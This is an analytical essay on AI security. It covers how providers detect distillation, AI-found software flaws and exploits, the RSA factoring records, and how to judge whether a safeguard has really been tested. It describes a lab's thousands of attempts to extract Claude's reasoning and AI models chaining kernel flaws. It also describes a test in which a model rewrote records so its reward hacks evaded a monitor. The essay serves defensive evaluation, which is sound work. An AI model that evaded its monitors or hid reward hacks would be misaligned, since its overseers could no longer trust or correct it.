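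Chinese officials had gone slightly further in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. No published evidence settles this. On either view, American models' answers are valuable enough to explain why companies would take the trouble to get them.

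### How providers watch their users

Classifiers that screen single requests do little against distillation, because each request may be harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of customers might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

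Providers look for patterns across requests and accounts. One signal is high volume, especially when an account's use is out of proportion to its subscription or a new account immediately uses all it can. Payment details can show that supposedly separate customers share a card. Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names, and Anthropic has strengthened them for its student, security research and start-up programmes because fraudsters often exploited those programmes. Providers can also link accounts by the timing of their requests. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests in sync, as if a program were dividing the work among them.

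Linking accounts matters because no single account may stand out. The 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges each, or about 19 a day over two months, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Some of those accounts may have been much more active than the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of thousands per account.

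Innocent customers can also produce all these signals. A new customer with a deadline may use a subscription heavily from the first day, and colleagues may share a company card. The American agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful for training. This has an advantage over closing the account, since the distiller may not notice the change and so may not open another account. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, and couldn't appeal.

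The distillers also adapt. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to get Claude to reveal the reasoning behind its answers. Anthropic's protections stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The high failure rate did little to hinder it, as was also true for the people who attacked published defenses against prompt injection.

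Attackers can also get access with stolen credentials. One criminal group stole API keys (the passwords that let software use an AI service) from several companies and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a real company with a real payment record, so checking the customer's identity at sign-up would not have helped.

### What the threat reports show

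Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and distillation. Some cases show why a provider needs to look beyond individual conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 fake profiles talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nobody could have told from a single conversation that users were being deceived and charged.

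In other cases, Anthropic had grounds to act only because users broke the rule on where Claude may be used. Two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, with mostly medical aims. The biology classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it can't determine a user's purpose. Anthropic closed both accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from places where it isn't available. It concluded that only approved users should have access to its models' most advanced biological abilities.

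The report is less useful for estimating how much misuse there is. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. Even a complete list would include only the misuse that somebody detected. A provider that finds 100 fraudulent operations has missed 25 if it catches 80 percent of them, and 900 if it catches 10 percent. In February, Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories engaged in distillation, and it has since disrupted distillation by seven. More laboratories may have started, or Anthropic may have become better at catching them, since it had been building new detection tools in the meantime.

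The operations that a provider detects are also likely to be the more careless ones. Technical details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, which helped Anthropic identify the company. A laboratory that left fewer traces might not appear in any report. Reuters' review of Chinese military papers is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the providers' monitoring, but it misses researchers who didn't publish what they did.

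Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Their safeguards may be part of the reason. One researcher studying dangerous flu viruses used only older, weaker Claude models, and Anthropic believes that its biology classifiers had kept him from using the better ones. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and investigations take time. Anthropic has also seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Misuse of Mythos should be easier to notice because there are so few accounts to watch, although someone using a partner's stolen key might look like the partner.

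## Software flaws that lay unexamined until AI made searching cheap

Anyone can download an open-source program and search it for flaws unobserved, whereas an AI company can close an account that breaks its rules. For decades the main obstacle to searching open-source software was the skilled work it required. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, nearly all of them without human steering. The software hadn't changed and breaking into it was worth as much to attackers as before, but finding flaws now took less skilled human work.

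### Old flaws in respected software

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for finding software flaws. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

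The oldest flaw described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over a network. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If there were about 40 findings, they cost an average of around $500 each.

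In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that let a stranger on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. It scanned hundreds of files over several hours and wrote a working exploit without help. Carlini and colleagues think the main advantage of this kind of search is that it covers every important file, including those that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". A system's reputation for security can therefore discourage people from checking whether it is secure.

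A flaw can go unreported for twenty-seven years even if people have examined the code. They may have missed the mistake, or noticed it and kept quiet.

The model also reduced the skill an attacker would need. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Professional testers said they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits that the model wrote in hours. Criminals couldn't use the model at the time, because Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software first. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Carlini and colleagues published their report, so outsiders could check only a few examples.

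### What earlier testing had missed

FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. Mythos Preview still found a flaw that let a specially constructed video crash FFmpeg. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. The search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

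The flaw appears only when a video has a structure far from that of any ordinary video, and random files are very unlikely to have it. Millions of tests therefore revealed little about this part of the code. The inventors of many published jailbreak defenses tested them in ways that had a similar weakness.

Carlini and colleagues believe, however, that auditors had already found almost all the simple flaws in such programs, and they doubt that anyone could easily use the FFmpeg flaw to do more than crash the program.

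The result was different for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, curl's maintainers had reportedly searched the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Two programs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that past testing protects mainly against attackers who search in the same way.

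### Protections that slowed the model and protections that stopped it

Operating systems also have protections that leave flaws in place but make them harder to use. Carlini and colleagues warn that developers may need to reconsider protections that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible". These may become much weaker because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and on a large scale. The researchers expect hard barriers to remain important.

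Linux supports both parts of the warning. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger from another machine. But after several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a successful remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layers of defense, which seldom let an attacker succeed with a single flaw.

The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control. One protection it had to overcome places the kernel at a random location in memory, so that an attacker who can alter memory doesn't know where to make the change. Carlini and colleagues class this as a hard barrier, but the model got past it by finding another flaw that revealed the location.

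The line between friction and hard barriers is therefore less firm than the warning suggests. A barrier that depends on a secret holds only until an attacker finds a flaw that reveals the secret, and searching with AI makes such flaws easier to find. The failure of the remote attacks is good evidence of what this model could do alone in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of what later models, or experts working with a model, could do. In the browser tests, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to make some of its attacks more severe.

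FreeBSD has a standard defense against the kind of mistake the model found, but the defense did not cover the affected code. Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the code they might have judged the flaw impossible to exploit. They learned that it was exploitable only because the model tried to exploit it.

### Finding flaws and using them

Epoch AI found much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview represents progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them. On Epoch's index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

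In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say this ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model. They were most concerned that the model could both build the separate parts of an attack and join them together.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and more spending would have turned up more flaws with any capable model. AISLE, a start-up, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found those flaws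 themselves.

Epoch AI thinks the practical improvement is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. These also reduce the cost of a search. If nine reports in ten are wrong, an expert has to check ten to find one real flaw, which can cost more than running the model.

If earlier models could have found many of the same flaws, then searching had already become cheaper before April, and those flaws survived a while longer because few people had paid for a thorough search.

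### How many flaws attackers use

The number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation between January and June, equal to 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier.

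Much of the fall in the share comes from the growing number of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If a shortage of known flaws had been holding attackers back, a much larger supply should have led to more early attacks. Attackers still ignore most flaws that others find, evidently because they have other constraints, probably including the work of building a reliable exploit, reaching victims and making money from them.

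Attackers seem to have used few AI-discovered flaws so far. VulnCheck found evidence that they had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent. VulnCheck's Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that advanced models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

That conclusion is reasonable for flaws that defenders find and report, but the figures provide little evidence about attackers' own searches. A flaw gets onto the list only when somebody discloses it. If a criminal finds one with a model and exploits it quietly, the flaw isn't counted as discovered by AI or as exploited until someone notices the attack. Many of the 1,061 flaws are also recent, and attackers may still use them.

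Attacks can also increase while the percentage stays steady. Clubic's November report still put the exploited share near 1.4 percent. If that share applied to all 100,000 flaws, attackers would have begun using about 1,400 flaws in less than eleven months. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws in all of 2025. The percentage also compares two different groups, since the exploited flaws include old ones that attackers have only recently begun using. Fewer than half of the 495 could have been exploited within a month of publication.

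Other ways of counting show different trends. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted only severe, newly published flaws and found that the number confirmed as exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Developers may therefore have less time to repair the few flaws that attackers want. None of these counts measures harm, because a flaw used once counts as much as one used against a million machines.

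### The factoring record

Cryptographers have a public measure of how much protection a key gives, and it also turned out to depend on how hard people were trying to break keys. RSA, a common encryption method, uses a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, or work out those primes, can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers and offered prizes for factoring them. Hall (2026), in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, notes that the contest ended well over a decade ago, but people kept working on the remaining numbers.

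| Challenge number | Length | Factored | Time since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | – |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | Early 2020 | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | About six and a half years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 16 days |

One team set the first two records with free software called CADO-NFS. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the second took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to 2,700 processor cores running for a year. Few groups had been trying, so the slow progress was poor evidence of what factoring a 1,024-bit number would cost. A reader commented on the post that it confirmed his view that the cost would still be many millions of dollars. He may have been right about the amount.

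Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Hall that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250, and called it "certainly feasible", though not easy. Three times RSA-250's 2,700 core-years is about 8,100, which is a lot of computing for a university but not for a large technology company. For six and a half years, the record showed the largest effort anyone had made and published.

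Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with the help of its coding agent, Devin. Weis (2026), who works at Anthropic, set the second record and announced it in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that both men had AI agents adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that both used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

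Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work on RSA-896 at about 30 GPU-years over ten days, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would have cost nearly $800,000. An attacker who already owned idle GPUs would pay mainly for electricity, and AI companies now own a great many GPUs.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors claims that RSA has been broken, attributes the factoring records to "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, far more than any attacker could supply.

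Older 1,024-bit keys now only slow down an attacker with enough money. According to Ivezic, Weis considers them vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs. Two months later, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure, but the estimate that breaking one would take a trillion GPU-years assumes that nobody finds a much better method of factoring.

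## How to tell a tested safeguard from an untested one

The RSA record stood for six and a half years largely because few people were trying to beat it. Anyone who relies on an unbroken filter or watermark needs to know whether it has survived for the same reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that survival should raise confidence in it. The result depends mostly on how likely it was that someone seriously tried to break the safeguard.

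### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be robust or weak. A robust one never fails, while a serious attack breaks a weak one 90 percent of the time. Let a be the chance that somebody makes a serious attack during the year. A weak safeguard then survives the year with probability 1 − 0.9a. After a year without a break, the probability that the safeguard is robust is

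0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9a)) = 1 / (2 − 0.9a)

| Chance of a serious attack during the year | Probability of robustness after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 95% | 87% |

If a weak safeguard has a 5 percent chance of being attacked in a year, and an attack would break it 90 percent of the time, it has a 95.5 percent chance of surviving the year. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence that it is strong.

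A longer record helps less than it seems to. If the chance of attack were 5 percent every year, independently of other years, it would take about 42 quiet years for the probability of robustness to reach the 87 percent in the last row. But the years are seldom independent, because whatever keeps attackers away one year usually keeps them away the next. If instead 5 percent of safeguards attract a serious attack every year and the other 95 percent never do, no number of quiet years can raise that probability above about 51 percent.

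The calculation also assumes that the owner would hear of a break. Members of 4chan got past image filters for weeks before the public noticed. If the owner has only an even chance of hearing about a successful attack, the 87 percent falls to 64. The calculation starts from even odds that the safeguard is robust, which may be generous given how many published defenses have failed when researchers attacked them. If the chance of robustness starts at 10 percent, a year with a 95 percent chance of attack and no reported break raises it only to 43 percent.

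The hardest number to estimate is *a*, the chance of a serious attack. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that two billion internet users can't each face a persistent attacker. Even with two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one. The chance of a serious attack on one person's account is therefore low. It is usually higher for a popular chatbot's filter, though few of XiaoIce's users wanted to make it misbehave. The best evidence is a record of attacks. A log of skilled attempts that failed is more reassuring than many years in which the operator noticed no attacks.

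### What a run of failed attacks is worth

If n independent attacks on a safeguard all fail, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the attacks' success rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each attack succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out any p that would make this outcome less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

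After 300 failed attempts and no successes, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is 1 percent. But an attacker who has a 1 percent chance per attempt and tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This holds for any number of attempts, because the limit is defined as the success rate that would give that many attempts a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Testers therefore need to make far more attempts than the attacker would. To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with 300 tries has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through, they would need about 17,500 failures in a row.

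The rule of three works only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. In one comparison by Jain and colleagues, attackers who couldn't see their earlier attempts failed in all 540 tries. The rule puts their success rate below about 0.56 percent per try, so they should win at most 8 percent of contests with 15 tries. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 36 percent of these contests because they learned from failure, which the rule doesn't account for.

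The attempts may also not be fully independent. If 300 rewordings of one idea all fail for the same reason, they are closer to one attempt than to 300.

### Questions to ask about a test

A failed attack is good evidence that a safeguard works only if the attacker was capable. The strength of the evidence depends on who the attackers were, what they knew about the safeguard, how much time and access they had, what they stood to gain, and whether they could change their approach after seeing the system's response.

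The same safeguard can get different test results depending on what counts as a successful attack. A tester who counts only complete answers to every forbidden question will report fewer breaks than one who counts a single partial answer. The tested safeguard may also be only part of the system people use, or a version that no company would release.

Readers should ask whether the testers could have published a bad result. Suppose a company commissions five tests of a weak safeguard that has an even chance of passing each one, and publishes only the passes. The company has a 97 percent chance of having at least one pass to publish. Readers would then see a genuine pass but not any failures.

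The date of a test matters because attackers improve and companies change their models. A test can also lose value through reuse. If a developer fixes every weakness a test finds and then reruns it, a perfect score shows only that the fixes worked. Anthropic tries to avoid this in training by keeping three things separate: the monitors and audits that find a problem, a simple test that recreates it, and the data used to correct the model.

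AI models can spoil a test of how they behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models can now more often tell a test from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

### A precise claim and a vague one

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, contains a claim that stands up well to these questions. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to search training records for "reward hacks", which are ways a model finds to score highly without doing the task as intended. In a first test, the monitor caught about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue. The hacks it missed included some in which the model completed only the graded part of the task.

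Anthropic then took hacks that the monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite the records to make the hacks harder to detect. With one rewrite, detection fell by 1 to 60 percent, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to ten rounds of changes, about 40 percent of the hacks dropped below that threshold.

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
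|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Claude Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's instructions |
| What did the attacker know? | In the longer test, the monitor's reasoning after each round |
| How much effort did it make? | One rewrite, or up to 50 (ten rounds of five) |
| Could it adapt? | Only in the longer test |
| What counted as success? | Detection below the threshold for a severe issue |
| Was it the whole system? | No, one key component |
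| Did Anthropic publish the failures? | Yes, though it removed some text elsewhere in the report |
| When? | Published in April 2026 |

Anthropic concluded that the monitor is "robust to one-shot obfuscation attempts but not adversarial iteration". This is a strong claim, even though the monitor is only partly robust, because it includes the conditions under which the monitor fails. Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, so they get no feedback from it. That is reasonable as long as Anthropic keeps the monitor out of training. The test also has weaknesses. Anthropic examined its own monitor, reported percentages without the number of hacks behind them, and used a model as the attacker where skilled people might have found other methods. Monitors that watch AI agents as they work are also untested until something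 has a reason to evade them.

The entry about the "key component" was a correction. Anthropic published the report on 7 April and three days later added a changelog stating that the red-teaming had covered one component of the monitoring system rather than the full system, and clarifying which datasets it had used. The full system could be stronger or weaker than that component, because other components might catch what it missed or fail to act on its warnings. Readers of the original version could have credited the whole system with one component's result. A dated correction lets those who relied on the earlier wording find out what changed.

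Peter Lee's statement that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay before releasing it is an example of a weak claim. He didn't say whether any of the testers were trying to make Tay offensive, how long they spent or what they found. His statement could be true even if nobody attacked Tay during the tests. Lee was apologising rather than reporting on a test, but the statement would have been just as uninformative if Microsoft had made it before the release.

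### Claims that no observation can refute

A warning that a safeguard is weak can also be too vague to test. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack can refute the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can refute the claim that it is insecure, because a bad outcome may simply not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who calls the password insecure can answer that the attack is still to come, and can give the same answer after another fifteen years.

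Nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary either, because that would require observing that a system without it will never suffer a bad outcome. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since a new attack can justify adding a measure but no evidence can justify dropping one. Herley cites a calculation that using a different random password for each of 100 accounts, as advised, could mean memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

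The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" has much the same problem. If people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can still defend it. They can say that it may be a backup that matters only when the main protection fails, that attackers may not have discovered the weakness yet or may have an easier way in, or that the attack may be very rare. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers could need to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference. Any of these explanations may be right, but together they let supporters explain away any result.

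Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, the claim was wrong. He warns against conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a supporter can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

A critic may say that an AI safeguard has survived only because nobody has seriously tried to break it, and that it will fail once people do. A failed attack won't refute this claim if the critic can reply that the attackers didn't really try. To make the claim testable, the critic could predict that five experienced people with full documentation will find a universal jailbreak within four weeks. If they don't, the critic was wrong that this much effort would be enough, though more effort might still succeed.

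People can learn from evidence that doesn't refute a claim. In the first example, a quiet year under almost certain attack didn't refute the claim that the safeguard was weak, but it cut the probability of weakness from 50 percent to 13. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories and even mathematical theorems, which researchers refine as they find counterexamples. A developer can refine a security claim this way only if it was definite enough for a counterexample to contradict it.

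### What bounty prices measure

A bug bounty offers a prize for breaking a safeguard. The company has authorised the attack, so the attacker faces no penalty (L = 0), and trying is worthwhile when the chance of success times the prize, p × B, exceeds the cost of trying, C. If capable people consider the offer and none of them claims the prize, the expected cost of a success, C / p, was probably higher than the prize. An unclaimed prize of $20,000 therefore suggests that a break would take more than $20,000 worth of those people's time.

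Competition weakens this conclusion. If 100 equally skilled people compete for a single prize of $20,000, each wins $200 on average. If their time is worth $50 an hour, each should give up after four hours, so the prize pays for at most 400 hours of shallow searching. They could all easily miss an attack that takes one person 30 hours of sustained work. A prize for every valid report, or a contract with a few experts, would pay for longer efforts.

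People don't work only for money, however. Participants earned about $15 an hour on average in Anthropic's public challenge and about $20 in its earlier private bounty, far less than most security experts charge. Presumably curiosity and reputation also motivated them. Both programmes got much more work than the prizes would have bought at ordinary rates, so the number of skilled hours is a better measure of a test than the size of its prize.

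A successful claim shows that the reward was enough for somebody, but that person might have accepted a tenth as much. A company can get closer to the real cost by starting low and raising the prize until someone succeeds, although people with a working attack may then wait for a higher offer. They may also keep the attack for themselves or sell it elsewhere if it's worth more than the prize. Several people may therefore already have a working attack even if nobody has claimed the bounty.

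An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence that a safeguard will stop attackers who value success more than the company offers to pay. If a jailbreak is worth $1 million to a criminal group, an unclaimed $20,000 prize doesn't show whether the group could break the safeguard by spending between $20,000 and $1 million. Prices in criminal markets are also hard to interpret. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, and a thousand compromised computers in developed countries for $100 to $180. Herley attributes the low price of credentials mainly to the difficulty of getting the money out, since banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a low price doesn't prove that breaking in was easy.

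### Guidance and safety cases

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for developers who want to test their safeguards properly. AISI argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the post introducing the paper, AISI says it wants to improve other organisations' tests as well as its own.

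A clear problem statement also addresses Herley's objection, because a test can show it to be false. Testers can check the claim that "a skilled tester with an ordinary account needs more than 40 hours to get a complete answer on this subject," whereas "the filter prevents misuse" is too vague to test.

Even a precise test result doesn't show whether a model is safe to release, because forty hours might be ample protection against one kind of misuse and far too little against another. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a misuse safeguard has to connect the test result to the harm the developer expects.

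Suppose a developer estimates that 500 people a year would try to misuse a model if it had no safeguards. Testers need about 30 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer thinks only 2 percent of the 500 have the skill and patience for that. The safeguards then reduce the number of successful misusers from as many as 500 a year to about ten. Now suppose that once a year somebody posts a working jailbreak online and the developer takes a week to block it. About ten of the 500 would try to misuse the model during that week, and all of them could use the jailbreak, so the leak would roughly double the number of successful misusers that year.

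Writing out the argument shows the developer that halving the repair time would prevent about as much misuse as stopping half of the skilled attackers. It also shows that the 2 percent is the weakest number. The testers measured the 30 hours, but the 2 percent is an estimate of how many people would care enough to spend that long. If a new use for the model raises that share to 10 percent, the number of successful misusers rises from 10 to 50, even though the test result stays the same. The developer therefore needs to state in the safety case what evidence would make it revise the estimate.

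### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders often can't answer questions about a company's tests because the company keeps the details private. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic gives it to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators must have expertise and must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

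Anthropic gave the most extensive access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

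METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how much those redactions can matter, although it assesses how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than a safeguard. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

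OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

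Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of the team's work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.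 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Von Arx's objection is relevant to what an assessor can learn about a test. Official documents may describe who attacked a safeguard and how the safeguard performed, but an employee is more likely to mention that the testers ran out of time or that an earlier attempt went badly. An assessor who can talk only to approved staff may never hear about a failure that nobody wrote down.

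Access is also of limited use if the company hasn't said anything definite enough to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly test this way. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement methods are especially immature. Claims about misuse filters are easier to state precisely, because a tester can see whether the model gave the forbidden answer and count the hours it took to get it.

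## When relying on attackers' indifference is reasonable

A company that tests its own filter may learn that a skilled person can break it in an afternoon. Keeping the filter, on the grounds that hardly anyone will bother to break it, is sometimes better than replacing it. Security researchers were defending such choices long before chatbots existed.

### The case for tolerating weak points

The argument for relying on attackers' indifference starts with the drawbacks of protection. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) argues that almost all systems were still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research mainly because good security is expensive to install and gets in the way of everyday work, so people learn from experience how little they can manage with. AI safeguards have similar drawbacks. PIGuard, the most resistant of the prompt-injection filters that Nasr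 and colleagues compared, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed.

The next premise is that attackers never use most weak points and concentrate on a few of those they do use. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi examined 75.7 million attacks recorded between 2009 and 2012. They exploited only 374 flaws, and fewer than 10 percent of those flaws accounted for more than 90 percent of the attacks. If protection takes substantial resources and attacks are this concentrated, defenders should focus on where attacks are likely.

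In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley criticises the opposite approach, which requires the defender to block every possible attack. Taken literally, it makes blocking 99 attacks out of 100 no better than blocking none, and gives no reason to fix one weakness before another. Few engineers believe this, and textbooks add that protection should be in proportion to the value of what it protects, but Herley finds that advice too vague to help anyone decide what to neglect.

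He argues that everyone needs protection from scalable attacks, such as spam. The best attacks to ignore are those that take effort for each victim, especially if few victims are worth the effort and the attacker can't tell which. One example is spying on a stranger's screen from nearby, since hardly any screens show anything worth the effort.

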